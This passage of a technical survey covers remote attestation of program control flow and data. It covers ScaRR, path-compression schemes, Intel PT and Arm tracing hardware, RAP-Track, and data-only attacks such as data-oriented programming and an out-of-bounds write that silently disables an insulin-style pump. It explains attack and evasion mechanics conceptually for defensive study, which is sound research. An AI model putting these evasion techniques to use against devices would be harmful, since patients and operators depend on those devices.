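A modified compiler computes the valid measurements in advance and stores them in a database. It also inserts code that reports each jump to the operating system's kernel, which acts as the root of trust. After collecting a set number of measurements, the kernel sends them in a partial report, authenticated together with the verifier's nonce and a sequence number. The verifier looks up each measurement in the database, checks that it starts at the checkpoint where the previous one ended, and checks the returns against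 a shadow stack.

Toffalini and colleagues show why the first two checks are not enough with a program that calls a function `a` from two places. `a` prints a number, which makes the print call a checkpoint, C. An honest run gives the measurements start to C, C to C, and C to end. An attacker who corrupts the return address of the second call can send the program back to the instruction after the first call, so that it calls `a` again. This produces start to C, C to C, and another C to C. These measurements pass both checks, because all of them are in the database and each begins where the last one ended. Only the shadow stack reveals the attack, because the second call returned to the instruction after the first.

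ScaRR was tested on SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of benchmark programs, using a PC with an Intel i7 processor. The prover generated between 250,000 and just over 400,000 measurements per second. The verifier checked an average of 2 million per second, ranging from 1.4 to 2.7 million. The ScaRR paper compares the verifier's speed with 110 to 30,000 jumps per second for earlier schemes, on the grounds that each measurement covers at least one jump. On these figures, one verifier could check the measurements from roughly five to eight provers of the same kind.

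The abstract in a web copy of Toffalini and colleagues' 2018 preprint gives a much higher figure, 222 million per second. This is almost certainly a conversion error, since the same copy prints 250,000 as "250250250K" and gives 2 million in its introduction and evaluation. The published version gives 2 million throughout.

The verifier reached that speed with measurements already saved on the same machine. When Toffalini and colleagues sent a million uncompressed measurements over a 10-megabit-per-second link, they produced about 80 MB of traffic. Transferring it would take about a minute, although the prover generates the data in about three or four seconds. Compression reduced the traffic by more than 95% on average. The verifier handled 1.6 million measurements per second with the best algorithm, ZStandard, but only 30,000 with the slowest, Bz2. Data-centre links are much faster, so uncompressed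 traffic from a single prover would matter less there.

The evaluation reports how fast the prover generates measurements but not how much the prover slows the programs down. The slowdown could be large, because every recorded jump requires a system call. Toffalini and colleagues also had to switch off the compiler's optimisations to match blocks in the compiler's internal code with blocks in the final binary, and they couldn't match them for two of the benchmark programs. Their tool also had trouble working out the destinations of calls to C++ virtual functions, which a program selects while it runs.

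Unlike C-FLAT's loop counters, ScaRR's sequence of measurements preserves order, but the verifier's checks use little of it. In the valve example from the previous section, an attacker opens the valve once more after the operator logs out. Every measurement in that run would be valid and would follow correctly from the one before. Toffalini and colleagues' threat model excludes attacks that stay within the control-flow graph.

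### Recording less: ReCFA, BLAST and ARI

ReCFA (2021) also targets ordinary programs on larger machines, but it needs no database of legitimate paths. Before sending the stream of jumps, it filters out calls that the verifier can infer from the binary, folds the repetitions that loops and recursion produce, and then compresses the rest. If a loop makes the same three calls a thousand times, the folded record contains only the three calls and a count.

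According to Ammar and colleagues, the result still contains the full path. ReCFA adds its recording code directly to the binary, so it works without source code, but this step failed on some benchmark programs. ReCFA also requires a trusted operating system.

BLAST (2023) uses path numbering, a technique from program profiling. Instead of logging each branch, the program adds an amount to a running total, and the amounts are such that every path ends with a different total. For two branches in a row, the first can add 0 or 2 and the second 0 or 1:

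```
first branch     second branch     total
left  (+0)       left  (+0)        0
left  (+0)       right (+1)        1
right (+2)       left  (+0)        2
right (+2)       right (+1)        3
```

The verifier can recover the path from the total by subtraction, so it doesn't need a list of paths. For example, a total of 2 means that the program went right and then left. With thirty branches, the total is below 2^30 and fits in four bytes, whereas thirty logged addresses would take 120 bytes.

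Recording one bit per branch would take no more space than the total. Numbering saves time, though, because the program can hand over one number at the end of a stretch instead of entering the protected environment at every branch. Ammar and colleagues attribute BLAST's overhead to switching into the protected environment, and that of ARI and C-FLAT to both switching and logging.

ARI (2023) attests the missions of autonomous vehicles and similar machines, whose control loops have to meet deadlines. To save time, it records only selected parts of the program in detail, which leaves gaps in the evidence. Ammar and colleagues warn that coarser schemes such as ARI may be open to the same attacks as coarse control-flow integrity, because some attacks would not appear in the evidence. Choosing what to record is therefore a security decision, made before anyone knows where the next bug is.

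### Predicting the path: SpecCFA and RESPEC-CFA

Embedded programs are repetitive. A thermostat, for example, reads a sensor, compares the value with a target, sets a heater, and repeats this a second later. SpecCFA (2024) lets the verifier use this repetition to shorten the log. The verifier picks sequences of jumps that it expects to see often, based on the binary or earlier logs, and sends up to eight of them to the device. Whenever the program follows one of these sequences, the device replaces it in the log with a short identifier. No information is lost, because the verifier knows which sequence each identifier stands for. If the program takes a different path, the device logs the jumps as usual.

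RESPEC-CFA, a successor by Tyler and colleagues, adds two kinds of prediction. The first predicts how each address begins. A small program's code sits close together in memory, so most of its addresses begin with the same digits. The device logs these digits once, after a special marker, and then logs only the rest of each address until those digits change.

The other prediction uses Huffman coding, a compression method that gives shorter codes to more frequent values. A compressor normally has to count the values first, which is a burden for a microcontroller. In RESPEC-CFA, the verifier builds the code table from earlier logs and sends it with the request, so the device only has to look up codes. In Tyler and colleagues' example, the program jumps to the address 08246188. The device drops the shared beginning, 0824, and replaces 6188 with a two-bit code from the table, which reduces the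 entry from 32 bits to two.

RESPEC-CFA was tested on six small applications, including a syringe pump, a GPS receiver and a Geiger counter. The table below shows how much smaller its logs were than those of TRACES, a scheme that keeps the full path.

| Method | Reduction in log size |
|---|---|
| Shared address beginnings only | 48.5–49.2% |
| Huffman coding only | 50.8–71.5% |
| Both | 68.7–90.1% |
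| Both, together with SpecCFA | 91.5–99.7% |

The reduction in the first row is close to its limit, since this method can remove at most two of every four bytes. The test device sent data to the verifier at 38,400 bits per second. At that speed, with the usual ten bits sent per byte, a 100 kB log would take 26 seconds to send. The combined reductions would cut this to between 0.1 and 2.2 seconds.

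RESPEC-CFA takes little memory, adding 134 lines of C code to the trusted software and a Huffman table of 737 to 1,000 bytes. The added running time may matter more. In the worst case, SpecCFA's matching adds about 9 microseconds per log entry for the first predicted sequence and 2.2 for each further one, or about 25 microseconds with all eight. A program that makes 10,000 recorded jumps per second would then need an extra quarter of a second for every second of work, not counting the time the other two methods take. The worst case occurs when the device tries seven wrong sequences before it finds the right one, so typical programs should do better.

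The reductions depend on how well earlier runs predict later ones. Tyler and colleagues built each table from earlier logs of the applications they tested, which is a favourable case. Without an earlier log, the saving is little or nothing, and a table that the verifier uses only once can be larger than the data it saves.

An attacked program is also likely to take paths that nobody predicted, so its log will probably shrink less than the log of an unattacked program. The coding must still be able to record those paths. Tyler and colleagues gave every possible byte a code, so the device can log a jump to any address. They note that a smaller table, covering only the addresses in the program's graph, would lack codes for some destinations of a hijacked jump.

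### Verifiers that learn, and verifiers that see only a proof

Most verifiers for these logs check the graph and keep a shadow stack. Ammar and colleagues found only two proposals that do something else.

RAGE, published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, trains a graph neural network on evidence from earlier runs. A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. It learns what honest runs look like, and the verifier treats a run that differs too much as an attack. The verifier therefore needs neither a list of paths nor a complete control-flow graph. In principle, RAGE can also flag an attack that makes only legal jumps, if the jumps form an unusual pattern.

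But the verdict is then statistical, and its value depends heavily on the false alarm rate. A device that reports once a minute sends 1,440 reports a day. If the verifier wrongly rejected 1% of honest reports, this device would cause about 14 false alarms a day, and a thousand such devices 14,400. Real attacks are rare, so nearly every alarm would be false. Some honest paths are also rare by design, such as an emergency shutdown, and a model trained on ordinary operation may reject them when the operator most needs to trust the report. A graph check doesn't reject paths for being rare, because an edge in the graph remains legal however seldom the program uses it.

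The other proposal, ZEKRA, uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the recorded path stayed within the program's control-flow graph. The verifier can check this cryptographic proof without learning anything else about the path. This helps when the device's owner doesn't trust the verifier, since a full log can reveal how a proprietary program works or what its user was doing.

ZEKRA moves the work of walking through the path from the verifier to whoever constructs the proof. The proof depends on the graph being correct. If the graph wrongly permits a jump to the factory reset, a run that makes this jump has a valid proof. The verifier never sees the path, so it cannot use the path to investigate an attack.

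### From the log to the bug

Ammar and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly overlooked the verifier's side. The usual argument for sending a full log is that a powerful remote computer can find subtle attacks in it and trace their causes. Yet most papers leave the verifier to future work or implement only the graph check and the shadow stack, both of which the device could run itself. The graph check also still has to deal with indirect calls. At the time of their review, Ammar and colleagues knew of no work that had concretely shown a verifier uncovering complex attacks and their causes from such evidence.

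A few designs had solved part of this problem. *GuaranTEE* (2022), a scheme for programs in enclaves, describes a verifier that follows the recorded path to the first edge that isn't in the graph. This locates the block where the attack first took effect, but the bug may be somewhere else. In a use-after-free bug, for example, the program keeps using memory after freeing it. An attacker can use this to overwrite a stored function address, and the program may not make a call through that address until much later.

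SABRE (Caulfield and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the review, addresses this problem. It takes a full log and the program's binary, without source code, looks for the instruction that corrupted the return address or function address, and then repairs the bug.

Tools for larger computers do something similar, but they start from a copy of memory made before the run. A microcontroller would have to store this copy while the program runs and then send it. SABRE instead starts at the wrong jump and works backward along the logged path to find which earlier instructions set the relevant values. It builds a partial picture of memory, using symbols for unknown values, and then follows the data forward until it reaches the write that caused the wrong jump.

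In the login program from the first section, the log would show that `read` returned to `admin` when the shadow stack expected `check`. This kind of analysis would then trace back to the last instruction that wrote to where the return address was stored, which is the copying instruction in `read`. Since that instruction is supposed to write to the 200-byte buffer, the bug is an overflow. SABRE can generate patches for buffer overflows and use-after-free bugs, and it checks that each patch works. Caulfield and colleagues' prototype supports two microcontroller families, Texas Instruments' MSP430 and Arm's Cortex-M, and accepts logs from existing attestation schemes.

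SABRE addresses only part of the objection. Its search begins when a return or an indirect call goes to the wrong place, so it cannot start if an attacker corrupts only the `auth` flag. A remote reader of the log should have the greatest advantage over a check on the device against attacks like this, which make only legal jumps.

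## Can the processor's own tracing hardware do the recording?

The schemes described so far record jumps either by adding instructions to the program, which slows it down, or by adding circuits to the chip, which rules out every device already in use. But many processors on sale have circuits that record jumps, which manufacturers built for debugging and profiling, and attestation researchers have tried to reuse them.

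Intel's tracing hardware is Intel Processor Trace (Intel PT), which first appeared in the fifth generation of its Core processors. Arm has a family of tracing circuits called CoreSight, and some of its microcontrollers have a much simpler circuit, the Micro Trace Buffer. GPUs have no publicly available equivalent, according to Lindenmeier and colleagues.

### What Intel Processor Trace records

While a program runs, Intel PT writes a stream of small packets to memory, leaving out whatever a reader could work out from a copy of the program.

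| Event | What the processor writes |
|---|---|
| Tracing starts | the address of the first traced instruction (TIP.PGE packet) |
| Jump or call to a fixed address | nothing |
| Conditional branch | one bit, 1 if taken and 0 if not (TNT packet) |
| Indirect jump, indirect call or return | the destination address (TIP packet) |
| Interrupt or exception | the address where it struck (FUP packet), then the destination |
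| Tracing stops | a closing packet (TIP.PGD) |

By default the processor also compresses returns. If a function returns to the instruction after its call, the processor writes a single bit, as it does for a taken branch, instead of an address. *perf-intel-pt(1)*, the Linux manual page for the tracing tools, lists a setting that turns this compression off. This produces more packets but may make decoding more reliable.

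### A trace decoded by hand

The program below is a version of the login program from the first section, with simplified addresses. Register r1 holds the address of the routine that sends the reply.

```
1000  call 2000                        read the request
1004  if auth is false, jump to 1010
1008  call 3000                        open an administrator's session
100c  jump to 1014
1010  call the address in r1           send the reply
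1014  end

2000  copy one byte of the request
2004  if bytes remain, jump to 2000
2008  return

4000  send the text
4004  return
```

Suppose one run leaves this trace, with return compression off and the packets in the order of the events:

```
start 1000 | 1 1 0 | 1004 | 1 | 4000 | 1014 | stop
```

The decoder starts at 1000. The instruction there calls a fixed address, so the decoder moves to 2000 without using a packet. At 2004 it meets a conditional branch and takes the first bit, 1, which sends it back to 2000. The next bit is also 1, so it goes back again. The third bit is 0, so the loop ends and the program has copied three bytes. For the return at 2008, the decoder uses the first address, 1004. For the branch at 1004, it uses the next bit, 1, which leads to 1010, so `auth` was false and this was an ordinary visitor. It uses the address 4000 for the indirect call at 1010 and the address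 1014 for the return at 4004.

The starting point, four bits and three addresses are therefore enough to recover all 13 instructions. Without the program, a 1 shows only that some branch was taken. The decoder needs the exact code that ran, so traces of programs that generate or modify their own code are hard to decode.

If an attacker overwrites the return address of the reading routine so that the program skips the test, the trace contains 1008 where it should contain 1004. The verifier detects the mismatch with its shadow stack. With compression on, the hijacked return would also be detectable because the processor would leave it uncompressed, as it compresses a return only if it matches its call. The trace of a run with a corrupted `auth` flag still looks like a real administrator's.

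Dessouky and colleagues, who designed LO-FAT, argued in 2017 that Intel PT could not be used directly for control-flow attestation because it reports only the events that static analysis cannot infer. This objection is fair for a device that has to hash every jump itself, but weaker if the verifier receives the log and has the binary, as in the example. Ammar and colleagues describe the ideal log as containing every jump whose destination is determined at run time, which is close to what Intel PT records.

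### Tracing circuits on Arm chips

On the development board described in *Towards a hardware-assisted information flow tracking ecosystem for ARM processors* (2018), each core has its own CoreSight trace macrocell, which traces only the instructions that change the program counter, such as branches. A funnel merges the cores' traces, and the result goes either to a 4 KB on-chip buffer or through a port to other hardware.

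The buffers are small, but they can hold the trace of a short run. *Object-to-Source Mapping under Optimization* (2026), a paper on measuring test coverage, includes a capture from a Cortex-M7 microcontroller. The test program evaluated a two-part condition 12 times, four for each of three inputs. The trace filled 128 bytes of a 2 KB buffer and contained 43 packets, with no sign of loss. In the trace, the program reached the second half of the condition in 8 of the 12 evaluations, as expected, because it skips the second half when the first is false. Two independently written decoders recovered the same sequence of instruction addresses. The experimenters read the buffer through the board's debug adapter, which is fine for testing software but gives a remote verifier no reason to trust the contents.

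The Micro Trace Buffer writes the source and destination addresses of every jump, uncompressed, into a circular buffer in memory. When the buffer is full, it overwrites the oldest entries. The log is easy to decode but grows quickly. On the Cortex-M33 in one prototype, the buffer is limited to 4 KB, or 512 eight-byte entries. A program that makes a million jumps per second would fill it in about half a millisecond.

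### What tracing hardware does not provide

Tracing hardware supplies only the log. A trusted component has to sign the log together with the nonce and a hash of the code. Without that hash, a verifier might decode the trace against a program that never ran.

The trace also needs protection before anyone signs it. On Linux, a kernel driver configures Intel PT, and tracing tools copy its output from a memory buffer. The driver's options include turning off all branch packets, or only the bits for conditional branches. Anyone who controls the operating system could therefore stop the recording during an attack, or rewrite the buffer afterwards. Intel recommends that tracing tools leave the configuration registers alone if another tool is already using them, but a hostile kernel can ignore this convention.

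Packets can also go missing. Intel describes a rare case in which the processor's internal buffers fill up. The processor stops producing packets until there is room, then writes an overflow packet and resumes. It does not compress later packets against the lost ones, so the decoder can pick up the path again, but the jumps in the gap are lost. Data can also be lost later if the software cannot copy the trace buffer as fast as the processor fills it. Gaps are tolerable in debugging, but they are a problem for attestation because a verifier that accepts them gives an attacker a reason to cause one, while rejecting them means sometimes rejecting an honest run.

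### Cheap to record, expensive to decode

Researchers generally report that the recording itself adds little overhead. *DeepCheck* (2019), which uses a neural network to look for hijacked jumps in Intel PT traces, attributes the low overhead to the packets bypassing the processor's caches. The Linux manual page, however, lists the performance impact among Intel PT's limitations because it varies with the use and the processor.

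The larger problem is the volume of data. According to the same manual page, Intel PT can produce hundreds of megabytes per second on each core, and decoding can take two or three orders of magnitude longer than collecting, so one second of tracing could take about 2 to 17 minutes to decode. A 32-core server that produced 200 MB per second on each core would generate 6.4 GB of trace every second. Published overheads for recording are therefore a poor guide to the total overhead of an attestation scheme.

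Papamartzivanos, Menesidou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Efficient Control-Flow Attestation with Software-Assisted Multi-level Execution Tracing*, tried to limit this overhead. Their design normally relies on eBPF, a Linux mechanism that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, to check the hashes of binaries and watch events such as system calls. The device switches on Intel PT for the critical processes only if the evidence from eBPF fails the verifier's check.

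This saves a lot of work, but detailed tracing starts only after an unusual event at the eBPF level, so it would miss a hijacked jump that causes no such event. Papamartzivanos and colleagues also assume that the tracer is part of the trusted software and leave its isolation out of scope, so they measure overhead, not resistance to a hostile operating system.

Those measurements are useful because the decoder ran at the same time as the program. In one test program, Intel PT traced the outer loop but not the inner loop. Papamartzivanos and colleagues varied the number of passes through the inner loop and ran the outer loop up to a million times. The table gives the longest times for each setting.

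| Inner passes | Program alone | With tracing and decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 s | 5.4 s |
| 10 | 0.016 s | 5.5 s |
| 100 | 0.15 s | 5.3 s |
| 1,000 | 1.3 s | 5.4 s |
| 10,000 | 13.0 s | 17.1 s |

In the first four rows the traced time hardly changes, although the program's own work grows about three-hundredfold. The added time depends on the number of traced branches, at roughly 5 microseconds per pass of the outer loop, and the paper attributes it to decoding. (The paper also prints slowdown factors as high as 2,184, but some of them don't match its timings.) When a program branches rarely, the decoder catches up with the end of the trace and has to go back to the last synchronisation packet and read forward again. This lengthened the run of a second test program, which has long stretches of plain arithmetic, from 13.9 seconds to 34.6.

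Decoding less of the trace saves more time than anything else. For the most complex of four other programs, reconstructing every instruction took 314 seconds, listing only the branches took 8.3 seconds, and listing only the branches in the main function took 1.2 seconds. With the last method, however, a memory bug in any other function could divert the program without the diversion appearing in the decoded path. None of these times includes comparing the path with a control-flow graph.

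Systems that use Intel PT to block attacks can't postpone decoding, because they have to detect an attack before it does harm. GRIFFIN (2017), PittyPAT (2017), and µCFI (2018) run their checkers in parallel with the program and pause it at sensitive system calls until the check catches up. This makes online checking practical, but part of the overhead is extra work on other cores rather than a slower program. An attestation scheme can move that work to the verifier's machine, but then it has to send the trace there.

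### Using the Micro Trace Buffer for attestation

Recording and decoding are easier to balance on a microcontroller, where programs are small and one trusted component can control the hardware. In *RAP-Track*, Joia Neto, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes combine the Micro Trace Buffer with TrustZone and the Data Watchpoint and Trace unit. This unit is another debugging circuit, and it can switch the buffer on and off based on the address of the current instruction.

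In the first measurements, the buffer recorded everything. The program ran at full speed, but the logs were between 1.9 and 217 times as large as those of a scheme that adds recording instructions to the program. Most of the excess consists of jumps to fixed addresses, which the verifier could read from the binary. A device that enforces control-flow integrity can check these entries and discard them, but an attesting device has to send them to the verifier.

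RAP-Track avoids this by rearranging the program before deployment. A tool moves every branch whose outcome the verifier can't predict into a separate region of memory and leaves a fixed jump in its place:

```
before                       after
1000  jump to address in r3    1000  jump to 5000            recording off
                               5000  jump to address in r3   recording on
```

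The watchpoint unit turns recording on inside the new region and off outside it, so the buffer omits the fixed jump at 1000 and records the jump at 5000 with its real destination. The tool adds some idle instructions because the hardware takes a moment to switch on. Each region uses two address comparators, and the Cortex-M33's watchpoint unit has at most four.

The tool handles each kind of branch separately to keep the log short. For an ordinary `if`, the program logs an entry only when the branch is taken, so the verifier can infer from a missing entry that the program went the other way. For a loop with unpredictable branches inside it, the program logs each pass. For a simple counting loop, it calls the Secure World once to record the loop's condition. Returns go into the log only if the return address was stored in memory, where an attacker could reach it.

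Before the run, trusted code in the Secure World hashes the program, makes it unwritable and configures both tracing units, which the program cannot reconfigure. If the log reaches a set size during the run, the hardware raises an exception and the Secure World sends a partial report before the buffer overwrites any entries. After the run, the trusted code signs the challenge, the hash and the log. The tracing hardware alone does not sign its log, protect its configuration or prevent lost entries.

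Joia Neto and colleagues compared RAP-Track with TRACES (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024), which enters the Secure World to record branches. On the same small applications, including the syringe pump, RAP-Track increased processor cycles by 2% to 62%, and TRACES increased them by 7% to 1,309%. The logs were similar in size overall, and for most applications the whole log fitted in 4 KB, so the device had to send only one report. RAP-Track's programs were usually slightly larger. The researchers chose TRACES because its code is public, so the comparison doesn't show how RAP-Track would compare with every optimised alternative.

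The prototype has limits that matter for real devices. It turns off interrupts in the Normal World while the attested program runs, which a controller with strict deadlines might not tolerate. It also runs on a single core without an operating system. Joia Neto and colleagues treat safe interrupt handling as a separate problem and refer to earlier schemes from members of the same group, including ISC-FLAT.

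Two earlier designs use CoreSight with TrustZone. According to Joia Neto and colleagues, LAHEL (2020) logs the address of each taken branch and a count of the branches not taken, so a loop fills its log with repeated addresses. It also relies on external debugging features, whereas RAP-Track's units are on the chip. *Retrofitting Remote Control Flow Attestation for Arm TrustZone* (Burmester, 2022), a bachelor's thesis, uses CoreSight to attest programs that run inside TrustZone itself. Its prototype extends OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the Secure World, and needs no custom hardware.

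### Tracing inside enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Tracing an SGX enclave would weaken its protection, because branches often depend on secret data. According to an older edition of Intel's developer manual, the processor produces no control-flow packets while it runs a production enclave, and tracing can resume after the exit. Timing packets may continue inside the enclave, but Intel states that they reveal no instruction addresses. The processor traces debug enclaves normally, but their relaxed confidentiality makes them unsuitable for real secrets.

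Intel PT can't attest the path of a production SGX enclave, even if the enclave's owner wants it to. Pott and colleagues instead used the processor's performance counters in their enclave scheme. A trusted security monitor must manage the buffer that holds the control-flow data, and less privileged software must not be able to access it. They expect that a modified processor that logs jumps directly could replace the counters.

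Whether tracing hardware can do the recording is less clear for Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA, which protect a whole virtual machine from its host. Intel's 2017 Xeon processors added support for tracing on machines that run virtual machines, and the 2021 generation added support for giving guests their own virtual Intel PT. On processors without the earlier feature, entering virtualisation mode switches tracing off (Intel, 2022). With the 2021 feature, an ordinary guest can trace itself if the host cooperates. This doesn't establish that a TDX guest can, or that it could rely on the result, since in TDX the host is a potential attacker.

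Schemes built on Intel PT don't carry over to SEV-SNP guests, which run on AMD processors, or to Arm realms, the virtual machines that CCA protects. Many Arm chips have CoreSight, but that doesn't mean a realm can use it safely. On Intel, AMD or Arm, the guest would need its own trace buffer in protected memory and a trace configuration that the host can't change without detection. Its attestation report would also have to show the verifier that both were in place before the program started.

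## What can be attested when the path is legal but the data is corrupt?

The hash chains, logs and trace buffers described so far record only jumps. To detect an attack that corrupts data without diverting a jump, a root of trust has to collect evidence about the data as well.

### From one corrupted variable to a whole computation

Ammar and colleagues divide data-only attacks into direct data manipulation and data-oriented programming. Direct data manipulation can be as simple as changing one variable, such as the `auth` flag or the `reply` pointer in the login program. Sha and colleagues use the term only for manipulating data that determines which path a program takes, but they also give an example in which no jump has to change. If a Linux program starts other programs with the `execve` system call, an attacker who can alter the call's arguments can run any command.

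In data-oriented programming, the attacker uses many small corruptions to make the program carry out a computation of the attacker's choosing. In 2016, Hu, Shinde and colleagues, in *Data-Oriented Programming*, explained the technique with a loop modelled on a file-transfer server. In simplified form:

```
repeat until connect_limit runs out:
    read a message into buf           (no check on its length)
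    if *type is NONE, stop
    if *type is STREAM:
        *size = *(srv->cur_max)       load
    otherwise:
        srv->typ = *type              copy
        srv->total += *size           add
```

The variables `type`, `size` and `srv` are pointers, which hold the memory addresses the statements operate on. Each overlong message can overwrite all three, so the attacker chooses on every pass which memory the server copies, adds or loads. Hu and colleagues call a statement controlled this way a data-oriented gadget, and a loop that lets the attacker run one gadget after another a gadget dispatcher.

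They show how to make this loop walk through a linked list and add a number to each element, using two messages per element. The first message makes the copy statement overwrite `srv` with the address of the current list element, and the add statement then changes that element. The second message selects the STREAM branch, whose load statement fetches the address of the next element. The server also makes every jump in the attack when it serves ordinary customers.

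Hu and colleagues searched nine real Linux programs and found 7,518 data-oriented gadgets and 5,052 dispatchers. An attacker could reach 1,273 of the gadgets through publicly known vulnerabilities. Eight of the programs had gadgets for arbitrary computation, and they confirmed that an attack could perform any computation in two of these. A tool found the gadgets, but Hu and colleagues had to chain them partly by hand, guided by intuition.

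One of Hu and colleagues' attacks stole the private encryption key of ProFTPD, a file-transfer server. The key lay behind a chain of eight pointers, seven of them at random addresses. Over 24 rounds, the attack made the server follow its own pointers to the key, so the attackers didn't need to leak any addresses first. Another attack overwrote ProFTPD's read-only code and started a shell by using Linux's library loader, which briefly switches off memory protection while it adjusts addresses.

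The attack on ProFTPD's code also matters for path attestation schemes that record jumps with instructions inside the program. An attacker who can rewrite the code by corrupting data alone can remove those instructions after the load-time hash is taken. RAP-Track is less exposed because its Secure World makes the program unwritable.

### Which data attacks a path log reveals

With a full log, a verifier can detect an attack on data if the corrupted value determines which branch is taken or how many times a loop runs, and if the verifier knows what should have happened. This is how C-FLAT could detect the wrong dose from the syringe pump.

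The log may also show the attack while it is corrupting the data. To overflow the 200-byte buffer in the login program, a byte-by-byte copying loop must run more than 200 times. If the log covers that loop, a verifier that knows the buffer's size can spot the excess. If the attacker raised `connect_limit`, a log of the file-transfer loop would show too many passes. A verifier that checks only the graph and the returns would accept both logs.

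Some attacks leave no trace in the log at all. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and Tsudik (2021), in *DIALED*, give an example of a device that injects medicine when a remote physician sends a request. This is the program in outline:

```
set = 1                         output port 1 drives the pump
settings[0] to settings[7]      eight values that determine the dose

inject(value, index):
    settings[index] = value     (no check on index)
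    dose = dose calculated from settings
    if dose < 10:               protects against an overdose
        output = set
        wait for a time proportional to dose
    output = 0
```

The array has eight elements, so index 8 is one place past its end. Suppose `set` occupies that place in memory. The table compares a harmless request, which stores a value that is already there, with an attack.

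| | Honest run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| Request | index 2, the value already stored there | index 8, value 0 |
| Variable overwritten | `settings[2]` | `set` |
| Calculated dose | 5 µl | 5 µl |
| Safety test | passed | passed |
| Value sent to the output | 1 | 0 |
| Medicine injected | 5 µl | none |

The program calls the same functions in the same order, and it waits equally long because the dose is the same. The two logs match entry for entry, although the patient receives nothing in the attacked run. If the value were 2 instead of 0, the device would switch on whatever is wired to port 2.

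### Recording memory accesses in hardware: LiteHAX

LiteHAX, published in 2018 by Dessouky, Abera and colleagues, adds circuits to Pulpino, the RISC-V microcontroller also used for LO-FAT. The circuits record memory accesses as well as jumps. *Flexible Hardware-Based Security-Aware Mechanisms and Architectures*, Dessouky's 2023 dissertation, which reprints the paper, explains that all data-only attacks known at the time worked by corrupting memory accesses, and that only load and store instructions access memory on this type of processor. A circuit that monitors these instructions therefore covers every access, and the program needs no modification.

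The verifier receives an encoding of the path and a short digest of the memory accesses. It reconstructs and checks the path, then works through the code along it, using symbols for unknown values, to determine which memory accesses an honest run would make. Because it analyses only the reported path, it avoids path explosion. Finally, it compares a digest of the expected accesses with the one it received. In the attacked run above, the first store goes to `set` instead of to an element of `settings`, so the digests differ.

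This comparison is simple if the verifier can predict every address. If it sent the request, it knows the index. If the index came from a sensor, any of eight addresses is legal for that store, and ten such stores allow 8^10, or about a billion, legal combinations. The verifier would then need the inputs too, or it would have the same problem with data that C-FLAT has with paths.

Dessouky and colleagues report that LiteHAX adds minimal overhead in speed and chip area. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues count about half as much extra logic in LiteHAX as in LO-FAT. However, LiteHAX sends reports continuously and the verifier analyses them as they arrive, so the device and verifier must stay connected while the program runs.

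### Comparing values between definition and use: OAT

Checking all of a program's data on the device is slow. Data-flow integrity, which blocks attacks locally, works out in advance, for each read, which instructions may write the value, then checks every read as the program runs. Hu and colleagues give its overhead as 44% if the analysis treats each function separately and 103% if it covers the whole program. SoftBound with CETS, a complete defence against memory errors, has an average overhead of 116%.

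Sun, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *OAT*, reduced the work by protecting only critical variables, and by checking their values instead of the addresses that instructions write to. Their rule is that a critical variable must have the same value when the program uses it as it had after the program last defined it:

value just before the use = value just after the last definition

A modified compiler adds a call at each instruction that legitimately writes or reads a critical variable. After a write, the Secure World of the Arm processor stores a copy of the value. At a read, it compares the value in ordinary memory with the copy. An attacker's write usually comes from an instruction that isn't supposed to access the variable, so it doesn't update the copy, and the check at the next legitimate read detects the mismatch.

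Across five embedded programs, OAT had to add checks in 20 to 57 places. An address-based method would have needed them in 45 to 842 places, because any write instruction might modify a protected variable. On average, OAT needed 74% fewer checks.

The compiler automatically marks variables that decide branches and loops as critical. Programmers mark others that matter for different reasons, such as a robot arm's target position. The compiler then adds every variable that influences these and every pointer to them.

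In the injection program, a branch depends on `dose`, so the compiler treats `dose` and the `settings` values it comes from as critical. The compiler does not include `set`, because no branch depends on it. If a programmer marks `set` as critical, the Secure World holds a copy with the value 1, and OAT detects the attack when the program reads 0.

To detect this attack, OAT also has to track the bounds of each critical array. The instruction that writes to `settings` is legitimate, so without bounds tracking OAT would accept its write to `set` and update the copy to 0. With bounds tracking, the Secure World ignores any part of a write that falls outside the array. It does not treat such a write as an attack in itself, since some working programs write out of bounds on purpose. OAT would still miss this attack if the programmer had not marked `set`.

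OAT compares the values on the device and sends the verifier only the result and a record of the path. This keeps the report short and the data private, but the verifier cannot examine the values.

Sun and colleagues built a prototype on a HiKey board, which has a fairly powerful Arm Cortex-A53 processor. OAT made the attested operations take 1.3% to 4.5% longer, averaging 2.7%. As with C-FLAT's syringe pump, the percentages are low partly because the operations take 2.5 to 10 seconds each. Starting and ending an attestation takes about 64 milliseconds, so an operation that normally takes 10 milliseconds would take more than seven times as long. The researchers also planted vulnerabilities in the five programs and designed attacks to exploit them. OAT detected every attack, but the researchers call these tests simple.

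### Data that passes between devices: DIAT

DIAT (2019), the drone scheme whose hash ignores the order of jumps, attaches evidence to the data that devices exchange. One drone may act on a position that another has measured, so it needs assurance about how the other produced that position. The evidence covers the control flow of the software modules that generated and processed the data, so the receiver does not need a report on everything the sender runs.

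This protects data in transit and detects a diverted path in a module that handled it, but it does not by itself solve the problem in the injection program. If a corrupted variable changes the position a drone reports without changing any of the jumps in the module that calculates it, the control-flow evidence is the same as for a correct report.

### Logging the inputs and running the program again: DIALED

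DIALED logs every input to an operation, without classifying variables as critical or ordinary, and the verifier uses this log to repeat the operation on its own computer. DIALED runs on the MSP430, a 16-bit microcontroller too simple for TrustZone. It builds on Tiny-CFA to attest the path and on APEX to prove that the operation ran to the end. APEX also protects the operation's memory from interference during the run.

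De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues define an input as any value that the operation reads from outside its own stack, the area that holds its local variables. Inputs therefore include sensor readings, network packets and global variables. An instrumentation tool adds a check to each read instruction. If the address being read lies outside the current stack, this check appends the value to the log. At the start of the operation, the program also logs the eight registers that can hold the operation's arguments. Another check stops the operation if any instruction tries to overwrite the log.

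In the injection program, the log would contain the arguments 0 and 8 and the value 0 for `set`. The verifier emulates the same code with these values, and the emulated program writes past the end of `settings`, as it did on the device.

For a small operation like this, the log is complete in a precise sense. Let s_t be the contents of the registers and the stack before step t, and x_t the input that the program reads in that step, if any. The processor follows fixed rules F, so

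s_(t+1) = F(s_t, x_t)

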